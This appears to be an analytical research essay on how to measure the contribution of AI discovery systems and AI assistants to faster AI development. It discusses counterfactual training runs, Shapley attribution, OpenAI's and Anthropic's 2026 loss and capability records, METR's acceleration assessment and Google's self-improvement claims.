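| AlphaEvolve | Kernel 23% faster | Yes, for Gemini | Training time down 1% | Not confirmed for the model that trained faster |
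| Yang's automated research | Pretraining time halved; accuracy up from 48% to 69% | Test models only | No | No |
| ASI-Evolve | 105 attention designs, cleaner data, new learning algorithms | Test models only | No | No |
| SOAR | Programs that solve puzzles | Yes, as training examples | Yes, for these puzzles | Yes, every round |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Better agent code | No, the model is frozen | No, only a better agent | The agent returns with the same model |
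| KernelEvolve | Kernels up to 17 times as fast | Yes, for advertising models | No | No |
| Sol-H3 | Faster code for generating videos | No | No | No |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Bug fixes, settings and harness code | Yes, in its own development | Plausible, but not measured | Plausible, but not measured |

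## How to separate a loop's own gains from other progress

SOAR's developers measured the gain from training a model on its own search results by running the same search with a model that had not had that training. Novikov and colleagues report no such comparison for AlphaEvolve, and it would cost far more, because Google would have to train another Gemini without AlphaEvolve's findings. Cheaper tests can partly answer the question, but only after someone defines what counts as "without the findings".

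### Two ways to imagine the alternative

Suppose Google had trained Gemini with the old tiling heuristic and kept everything else the same, including the chips, the data and the training time. The next AlphaEvolve, running on that Gemini, would probably find slightly less. The difference is what AlphaEvolve's earlier findings contributed, provided that nothing else would have taken their place.

Without the loop, Google's engineers, an autotuner or another company's model might have found an equally good heuristic some months later. The loop's own gain would then be only the saving made before that date.

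A change can count as a gain when compared with leaving it out, but not when compared with what would have happened without the AI system. Removing AlphaEvolve's simplification of the TPU circuit would make the chip worse, but the usual design tools would have made the same simplification anyway.

Nobody knows when the engineers would have found the heuristic, but they could assign probabilities to different dates. Suppose the heuristic stays useful for 36 months, until new chips make it obsolete. If the engineers were equally likely to have matched it after six months or not at all, AlphaEvolve's expected head start is 21 months, and the loop gets credit for 58% of the total saving.

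Removing the loop's findings without replacing them is the better way to check whether the loop works at all. Estimating how much sooner better models will arrive requires knowing the loop's head start, which is how much earlier it made those findings than they would have been made without it.

### Training with and without the findings

The most direct test is to train the same model twice, once with the original code and once with the modified code. Chi and colleagues do this on a small scale in AI4AI-Bench, running both versions from scratch with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator. For the large training run in the earlier examples, the extra run would take about 4.2 million chip-hours and cost $8.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

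Even then, random variation between runs could easily hide the effect. In the earlier scaling-law example, a 1% saving lowers the pretraining loss by 0.00025. If the losses of otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.001, Google would need about 128 runs with the finding and 128 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

Google can avoid this problem when measuring a kernel improvement. The tiling heuristic leaves the calculation unchanged, so Google can time the same training steps with the old and new heuristics and measure the saving in minutes. With the old heuristic, the same training time would have produced a model trained for 1% fewer steps. To produce that model, Google can resume training from a copy saved near the end of the real run. Training usually finishes with a phase of smaller and smaller adjustments, so the copy would have to enter that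 phase slightly early. Because the two models share almost all of their training, comparing them also removes much of the chance variation.

A new training recipe changes what the model learns, so there is no shortcut for measuring its gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested well-known recipe changes one at a time on small models and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the changes each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that all the changes together would make training 21.7 times as efficient, but combining them made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Some of the gains evidently overlapped. A developer who tested AlphaEvolve's findings one at a time and multiplied the results could likewise overstate their combined value.

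Tests on small models can also give a wrong estimate of how much a single change helps. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. A test at the smaller scale would have missed most of the transformer's advantage at the larger scale.

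Comparing two runs of a fixed recipe, one with the findings and one without, also misses their indirect benefits. Researchers who use the faster kernel can run a few more experiments, and engineers who no longer have to write tiling heuristics can work on something else.

### Changing only the base model

A developer can instead run the same search with two base models, keeping the search code, evaluator and budget fixed. This isolates the last of the four links, the base model's effect on the discovery system. The comparison needs no new training run if both models already exist, and AlphaEvolve can work with different language models.

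This year's Gemini differs from last year's in everything Google changed in between, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the loop's effect. But the comparison can help estimate how much the system's output rises with effective compute. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises output by e percent, and timing shows that the system's findings saved 1% of training, the self-applied gain is about e percent. With TasteVal's rough values for e, 0.2 to 0.85, about 2 to 9 of every 1,000 discoveries the system makes in a year would result from its earlier findings. That is too few to detect by counting discoveries, but the training savings and e can be measured separately.

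This calculation works best with models that share a training recipe and differ only in training compute. Two generations of Gemini may also differ in the amount of code in their training data. The extra code could then account for a large gap between them and make e look too high.

A comparison of two models on the "same budget" also depends on how the budget is defined. If each model may propose 1,000 programs, the more expensive model has the advantage of spending more money, and if each may spend $1,000, the cheaper model gets more attempts. Engineers have also usually tuned the prompts and search code for one of the models, which puts the other at a disadvantage that better prompts might remove.

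### Repeating an old search with another model

Suppose AlphaEvolve finds a second improvement using a Gemini model trained with the help of the first heuristic it found. If Google repeats the search with the older Gemini model and gets the same improvement, the newer model was not necessary for the discovery and at most made it faster.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of this kind. Outside researchers used a machine-learning task that depended on five unpublished insights. Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, build and test what Mythos Preview found. The comparison suggests that the newer model mattered for some of the insights, and the estimate gives a rough idea of how far ahead of a person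 it was. However, the task suited AI unusually well because success was easy to check. The model also had too little time to run many experiments.

The insights had to be unpublished because the answers might otherwise be in a model's training data. For example, the 2025 AlphaEvolve white paper gives the system's scheduling heuristic in full. A newer model that appears to rediscover the heuristic may have memorized it, so a fair repeat needs a model whose training data ends before the paper came out.

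Luck is another difficulty. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which an evolutionary search had reached a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten times for each. The new programs nearly always ran, but they were almost never identical to the original, and they typically reached 76% of its score. Any record is partly luck, so even the original model would often fall short of its own best result. A fair comparison therefore uses repeated runs of both the old model and the new one. A single failure is also weak evidence, since a model with a one-in-five chance of success per search will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

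The comparisons in such a test should include methods that use no language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and tuned the numbers in them by Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the next settings. With 24 evaluations, the tuner matched or beat the full search's final result for 13 of 15 programs. The tuner started from programs that a language model had written, so it could have replaced only the later part of the search. For a tiling heuristic, the equivalent comparison is an autotuner that chooses the tiles.

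Old systems are hard to find and run again. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider revived SAT solvers from around 2000. These programs work out whether a logical formula can be true. The source code of one solver seemed to be lost after its author retired, and another did not run on a modern operating system. To repeat AlphaEvolve's kernel search, Google would have to deliberately keep the old Gemini, the old kernel and the same generation of TPU.

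If another model successfully repeats a discovery, that shows it could have made the discovery but not that it would have, because someone would still have had to think of the problem and write the evaluator. Other companies had no access to Gemini's kernel, so only other people or systems inside Google could realistically have found the tiling heuristic.

### Recording where each change came from

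All of these tests require the developer to know which changes came from the discovery system. For each change to the training code, a useful log would record who or what proposed the idea, who or what wrote the code, the evaluator's score and the training runs that used the change. These records are easy to make at the time but may be impossible to reconstruct a year later. If engineers also make each change easy to switch off, they can later train with and without any group of changes.

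Separating a loop's own gains from other progress takes detailed records, even for searches alone. The dataset that Pelleriti and colleagues built covers 10,672 programs and 18,400 calls to language models. It includes each program's prompt, score and parent, and leaves out searches that nobody could run again. A developer would also have to connect similar records to its training software, where people and several AI systems may edit the same file.

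The source of an idea is harder to record than the author of the code. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview internally, some staff credited the model with major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than first described, or different. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and sometimes the credit became unclear once the whole timeline was known. Anthropic says it checked only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

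The amount of code is an even worse measure of the work's value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But a tiling heuristic a few dozen lines long may save 1% of all training time, while thousands of lines of charts and tests save nothing.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies keep a wider set of records, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes to computing instead of people, and how they divide their chips between uses. These records would show how far AI has taken over the work, but not how much this improves the next model. Chan and colleagues recommend combining several measures because each is imperfect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that more automation may be needed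 just to keep progress at its current pace. In that case, AI could do a growing share of the research without any visible acceleration in progress.

Outsiders rarely see such records, because companies treat code histories and research data as trade secrets. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists, among the unpublished evidence METR received, some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for research acceleration.

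### Why the effects don't add up

Even with perfect records and unlimited training runs, an arithmetic problem would remain. Suppose a discovery system scores 100 points with its original base model. The table gives invented scores for the system when its next base model benefits from the system's findings, from other progress, from both or from neither.

| | Without other progress | With other progress |
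|---|---|---|
| Without the findings | 100 | 150 |
| With the findings | 101 | 153 |

The findings alone add 1 point and the other progress alone adds 50, but together they add 53. The remaining 2 points appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because a better model makes better use of the extra training.

The self-applied gain is 153 − 150, or 3 points, because that is what the next system would lose if Google removed the findings and kept the rest. By the same reasoning, the other progress is worth 153 − 101, or 52 points. These add up to 55, which includes the 2 shared points twice.

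The Shapley method, from cooperative game theory, divides the total without counting anything twice. It adds the causes in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The findings add 1 point if they come first and 3 if they come second, for an average of 2. The other progress adds 50 points if it comes first and 52 if it comes second, for an average of 51, so the two averages add up to the total of 53.

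So the findings are worth 3 points when deciding whether to keep them and 2 points when dividing up the credit. In practice, Google has only two of the four cells, the old model without the findings and the new model with them. To fill the other two, it would have to train the old model again with the findings and the new model again without them.

Fichte and colleagues ran three old SAT solvers and three new ones on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The following numbers of solved problems are averages over the three solvers in each group.

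| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 52.7 | 80.0 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 93.7 | 191.0 |

New solvers alone add 41 solved problems and new hardware alone adds 27, but the two together add 138, so about half of the improvement needed both. The Shapley method attributes 76 of these problems to the solvers and 62 to the hardware. The results also depend on which old solver is the starting point. The newer computer helped Grasp solve only 3 more problems, but it helped siege solve 56 more.

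For AI models, researchers have usually estimated the missing cells with a formula. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied the Shapley method to image classifiers and gave better algorithms 71% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, with the rest going to more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They fitted the losses of 231 models to an equation of this form:

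L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is the time in years. The rates a and b describe how quickly better algorithms make parameters and data more effective, and the other letters are fitted constants. The equation can predict the loss of a model that nobody trained, such as a GPT-3-sized model with 2018 algorithms. Four causes give 16 such combinations and 24 orders to average over.

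Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, algorithms were credited with only about 7% of the improvement, and larger models and more data with the rest. Between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, the share credited to algorithms was 41%. Ho and colleagues warn that these contributions are hard to separate because developers introduced better algorithms and larger models at the same time. They also warn that the method can't reliably measure the effect of a single innovation. It therefore couldn't isolate the gain from one tiling heuristic, which also arrived alongside other improvements.

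### The share in logarithms

When improvements multiply, each one's share of the credit depends on the order in which you count them. Suppose training becomes six times as efficient in a year, partly because of a 1% time saving. If you count the saving first, it raises efficiency from 1 to 1.01, which is 0.2% of the total increase of 5. If you count it last, it raises efficiency from 5.94 to 6, which is 1.2% of the increase.

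Logarithms remove the difference, because they turn multiplication into addition. The share is then the same in either order:

share = ln(1/0.99) / ln 6 ≈ 0.0101 / 1.79 ≈ 0.6%

This agrees with the earlier estimate that the saving is worth about two days of progress, or about 0.6% of a year. If larger training runs also count, the effective compute of leading models grows about 26-fold a year, and the saving's share of a year's progress drops to 0.3%.

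In 2024, Ho and colleagues did the same calculation for the transformer. They estimated that it made training about 7 times as efficient, and that all algorithmic improvements over nine years, including the transformer, made training about 20,000 times as efficient. Dividing the logarithm of the transformer's gain by the logarithm of the total gain attributes about 20% of the progress to the transformer, or nearly two years' worth.

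Logarithms fully solve the problem only if the causes multiply. In the invented example they don't, because the findings raise the score by 1% with the old model and by 2% with the new one. A developer would still have to average over the two orders, and the findings would get 3.5% of the total. The share also depends on what is measured. A 0.6% share of the growth in effective compute may not be a 0.6% share of the growth in discoveries, because compute gained from a faster kernel may have a different return elasticity than better data does.

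### Whether many small findings add up

A single heuristic may be the wrong thing to measure, because small savings compound. Google has used AlphaEvolve widely since 2025, and a hundred savings of 1% would together make training 2.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half the progress of a year in which efficiency improves sixfold.

To account for half of a sixfold gain in one year, a discovery system would need about 89 separate 1% savings. If the savings overlapped as much as the recipe changes that Gundlach and colleagues combined, it would need about 130. One kernel can't supply many of these savings, so the system would have to keep finding new parts of the training process to improve.

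Two changes account for 88% of the 2017–2023 efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured in logarithms: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. These figures rely on extrapolation from small models and leave out improvements in data, but they suggest that a system could find dozens of small savings and still contribute less than one researcher with a major idea.

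Given this objection, a better experiment would be to remove all of a discovery system's findings at once, which takes only one extra training run and accounts for any overlap between them. The effect would also be much easier to detect. Fifty savings of 1% allow 1.65 times as much training in the same time, which lowers the loss in the earlier example by about 0.012. This is roughly 50 times the effect of one saving and 12 times the assumed variation between runs, so a single pair of runs would probably be enough.

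### AI's part in the other progress

Another objection is that the other progress now depends partly on AI too. If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, then some of the improvement in Anthropic's data and recipes also depends on AI, and a comparison that removes only a discovery system's findings doesn't remove that contribution. Some of the 50 points of other progress in the example may therefore come from a second, larger loop.

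Growth accounting can't separate a loop's own gains from other progress. Economists divide a country's growth between labour, capital and a remainder they call productivity. Ho and colleagues reach their sixfold figure in a similar way, by attributing to better software the capability gains that extra compute doesn't explain. This remainder combines human ideas, AI-written code and AlphaEvolve's heuristics.

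A developer can add AI assistance as a third cause, which makes eight cells instead of four, but has to define what it would mean to have no AI assistance. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one definition in examining Anthropic's report of a fourfold productivity gain. On one reading of that figure, the company is as well off with AI as it would be if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in one. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

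*My picture of the present in AI* estimates a smaller effect, with AI making engineering about 1.6 times as fast. It estimates that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research, research also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. If so, AI assistance accounts for 13% to 17% of a year's progress, more than 20 times the share that comes from AlphaEvolve's 1% saving.

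Only part of that is feedback. An assistant built without AI help would also speed up research. The self-applied gain is the extra help researchers get because earlier assistance made the current assistant better. If progress is 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast for a year, a company ends up 1.8 to 2.4 months ahead of where it would have been without AI, so its researchers have an assistant that would otherwise have arrived about two months later.

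The company could measure what those two months are worth by giving some researchers, chosen at random, the assistant from two months earlier and comparing their work with that of their colleagues. Chan and colleagues propose similar randomised comparisons, though they expect them to take much more effort than a staff survey. The company would need many researchers to detect such a small difference, but it would not have to train another model.

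## What developers' published records show about the cause of recent gains

Outsiders can't train Gemini or Claude both with and without a discovery system to measure what the system contributed, but in the autumn of 2026 several developers published records of their own progress. The effect of one faster kernel is too small to show up in these records, though the effect of a company-wide loop, in which many AI systems together speed up research on their successors, might be large enough.

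### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed 13 OpenAI losses that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. They fitted one straight line to the losses up to February 2026 and a steeper one to the losses after that. From February to November, the steeper line falls by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier pace of 0.022 a year.

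The later line is about seven times as steep, but the exact ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

The earlier line is nearly flat because there was little progress for a long period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The improvement began with GPT-5.3.

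Steady progress should make the loss fall more slowly over time. In the scaling-law example, α is 0.05 and the part of the loss that more compute can remove is 0.5. If effective compute grew 26-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues' figures imply for leading models, the loss would fall by 0.075 in the first year, 0.064 in the second and 0.054 in the third. Relative to the rate expected from these illustrative constants, OpenAI's loss fell much more slowly before February 2026 and about twice as fast afterwards. A good explanation of the recent gains also has to account for the earlier slow progress.

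Some of the slowness may come from the measurement. Pretraining loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's numbers may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. For example, if a model's total loss on a file is 100, its average loss is 0.5 when the file is cut into 200 tokens and 0.526 when a new tokenizer cuts it into 190, even though the model predicts the file equally well. That rise is larger than a year's fall at the old pace, so an uncorrected change could have hidden real progress around 2024. The GPT-4o tokenizer would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

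The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The sample is also all code, so a developer that added more code to its pretraining data would lower its loss on this sample more than its loss on other text.

OpenAI measures the loss on this curve before reinforcement learning begins, so better reinforcement learning cannot directly account for the fall. Larger training runs, better data, better model designs and AI help with any of these remain possible causes. Cotra and Denain write that more data would help. Knowing the training compute behind each model would be especially useful, since it would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

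### Two years of research arriving at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation that needs no help from AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. During those two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining, which gw treats as common knowledge. Once engineers had solved the problem, they could apply two years of human research together, and they could also use computing power that OpenAI had acquired in the meantime but not yet put into pretraining.

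That would cause a sudden fall, and further increases in scale could prolong it for a while. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI therefore had time for at least one more large run.

A rough calculation suggests that a backlog of this kind is big enough to account for the gain. With the same illustrative constants, lowering the loss by 0.117 takes about a 200-fold increase in effective compute, or about 20 months of ordinary progress at 26-fold a year. Nine months of ordinary progress would fall short, but a two-year backlog would more than make up the difference.

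OpenAI had also made part of this improvement earlier. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Reaching that loss therefore didn't require the AI agents of 2026, though they may have helped OpenAI reach it with a cheaper model.

Other research makes it plausible that fixing one problem could lead to so much progress. Patel and Han argue that better model designs have been valuable mainly for making larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, rather than for saving compute. Davidson calls innovations that help only large models scale-dependent. A developer that can't scale up gets little from these innovations, but it gets all their benefits at once when it finally does.

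gw does not claim that this account is definitely true, but considers it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. It also doesn't exclude AI help, since agents may have found some of the faults that had held pretraining back. The main difference lies in what should happen next. If OpenAI is working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow down once the backlog is gone. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the fast pace could continue through 2027.

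### Why loss and capability disagree

If a company-wide loop caused the fall in loss, one might expect OpenAI's models to improve faster in other ways. METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or in its own capability index, which it uses in evaluations such as those in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

In a December 5 research note, which Techkoll summarises, METR researchers proposed why benchmark scores can rise even if pretraining loss hardly changes. The loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on a benchmark the model can write many tokens to work through a problem before it answers. Some models use those tokens much better than others, and progress in this skill can raise scores. The researchers call this a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly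 than its full reports.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI, a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. For comparison, GPT-5 scores about 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The balance may have shifted the other way in 2026, with pretraining improving faster just as gains from reinforcement learning slowed. Capability scores could then have kept rising at their old pace. Alternatively, progress may have accelerated without the scores showing it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that indices like the ECI may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

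The loss record alone can't show that OpenAI's models as a whole are improving faster. It is compatible with a loop that has sped up only pretraining, and with no loop at all.

### How much faster Anthropic has been moving

The evidence from Anthropic is almost the reverse of OpenAI's, because the clearest change is in capability scores. AP reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and saw internal benchmark scores, training data and staff interviews.

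The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other calculation methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The estimate could be too high if models were trained too closely to the benchmarks, or because Anthropic's progress was comparatively slow in the earlier period.

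A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a one-off jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the public models' scores on their own. The internal models that METR included make that explanation much harder to defend, because their scores keep rising steeply after Mythos.

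Recent progress may include both a jump and a faster trend. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the pace afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier pace. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos raised this to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

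METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, and judged that factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, while *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a factor of 1.15 to 1.2. After a full year at these rates, Anthropic's head start from AI would be about eight months, compared with about two months by the earlier estimate. Eight months is probably too high, because AI's share seems to have been smaller at the start of the year.

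Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid giving useful information to competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One of the staff comments that dprkay quotes reads "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

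Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's conclusion would imply if it is correct. She is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Let w be the share of the earlier growth in effective compute, in logarithms, that came from better software and not from larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at the old pace, software has to improve x times as fast as before to double the total, where

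w × x + (1 − w) = 2

so x = 1 + 1/w. If software accounted for half to two thirds of the earlier growth, x is between 2.5 and 3, which agrees with Cotra's estimate. She then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

Cotra also assumes that software progress is proportional to the square root of research labour times the square root of experiment compute. Without extra experiment compute, speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about 10 times, meaning AI would let each researcher think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast. Some informal staff polls gave a similar figure, 12, but METR gave them little weight because people had answered without much thought.

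METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the tenfold estimate. AI may explain less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the square roots may be wrong. If labour matters more than experiment compute, so that its exponent is 0.8 instead of 0.5, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes only about 3 times as much labour.

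Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that progress sped up although training compute grew no faster, which counts against the view that more research labour barely helps without more compute. The result doesn't rule out a limit that appears later, when progress is several times as fast as it is today. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role needs another explanation for the acceleration, such as progress becoming easier, or Anthropic expanding its staff or experiment compute unusually quickly. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in staff or experiment compute. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

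### Reinforcement learning arriving late

OpenAI had a similar speedup in 2024, before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. Models trained to reason step by step made a one-off jump and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. Epoch AI does not single out one cause, because several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer.

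The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a benchmark that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on these conditions, though the data from before reasoning models covers only about a year. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

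After METR's assessment, nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by company in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024, and Anthropic's trend became about twice as steep in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about a factor of two. If coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the earlier one, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may instead be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year or so earlier.

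The steady rise in the scores of Anthropic's internal models is evidence against a single jump at Mythos, but it doesn't show what caused the gains. OpenAI's speedup in 2024 was also a lasting change in pace, so a lasting change at Anthropic could have the same cause. METR's finding that factors unrelated to AI probably helped in late 2025 also fits nostalgebraist's explanation, although the public version doesn't identify those factors.

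The comparison with OpenAI further supports nostalgebraist's view. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily. If such agents were enough to double the pace at Anthropic, they should have caused a second acceleration in the capabilities of OpenAI's models, but METR sees no break in the trend in early 2026. However, OpenAI may have benefited less from its agents, or AI help may have made up for shrinking gains from reinforcement learning.

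Anthropic's loss curve is a partial test of nostalgebraist's explanation. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve on December 4 in response to Pachocki. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but hardly changed the loss. If reinforcement learning fully explained Anthropic's acceleration, pretraining loss should have kept falling at its old pace. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This suggests that something besides reinforcement learning has improved.

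OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different test data, so their loss curves are not directly comparable. METR suggests that OpenAI's break looks sharper partly because its loss was nearly flat before 2026, whereas Anthropic's had kept falling. That would also fit gw's account, since Anthropic would have had less of a backlog to work through.

The curve also doesn't show whether people or AI produced the gains. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were more capable than any model before them. This agrees with METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the better algorithms could have come from people, AI assistants or discovery systems. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most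 important resource" for AI research, so extra chips for experiments could have helped even if the final training runs didn't grow any faster.

METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is the best reason to doubt that nostalgebraist's explanation is complete. Outsiders have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust, and it applies mainly to the pace in October 2026. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance may have become the main cause later.

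### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers how much researchers use agents, how well the agents perform and what the researchers produce. According to Udinmwen's account of the main results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference.

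The 46% average depends on which tasks researchers give agents. If they mostly choose tasks they expect agents to handle, the average overstates what agents could do with a random sample of research tasks. It can also rise because researchers get better at choosing tasks, even if the model stays the same.

Inference code is the category closest to AlphaEvolve's work on kernels. A discovery system could still succeed there despite the low success rate, because it can make more than one attempt. If each attempt had a 25% chance of success and attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 76% of the time, and a good evaluator would identify it. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the benefit would be smaller.

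The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly in February 2026, and people must have chosen the recipes for those models before then. Even in March, agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, half the October figure. So AI assistance was probably not the main cause of the first part of the fall, though it could have contributed more to the models OpenAI trained later in the year.

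Greater use of agents does not speed up progress proportionately. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress would probably not increase as quickly as these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

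OpenAI's data strongly suggests that agents contribute to its research but don't yet do all of it. Their share could still fall anywhere within a wide range.

### Google's claim about Gemini 4

Google has the best-documented discovery system in its own training process, but of the three companies it has published the least evidence about what caused its recent gains. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Google and other leading developers to publish their pretraining losses, as OpenAI had done.

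Koray Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement in an interview. The News International links his claim to a faster launch schedule, with Google releasing four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. The article gives no figure for how much of the improvement came from AI. The number of releases is also a poor measure of progress, because a company can release several versions that share most of their development.

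According to Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

These numbers support Kavukcuoglu's claim insofar as they show that AI now takes part in most of the programming behind Gemini. They don't show how much of that help came from AlphaEvolve, or how much better or earlier Gemini 4 is because of it. More chips may also have contributed to the gains, since Google's parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year.
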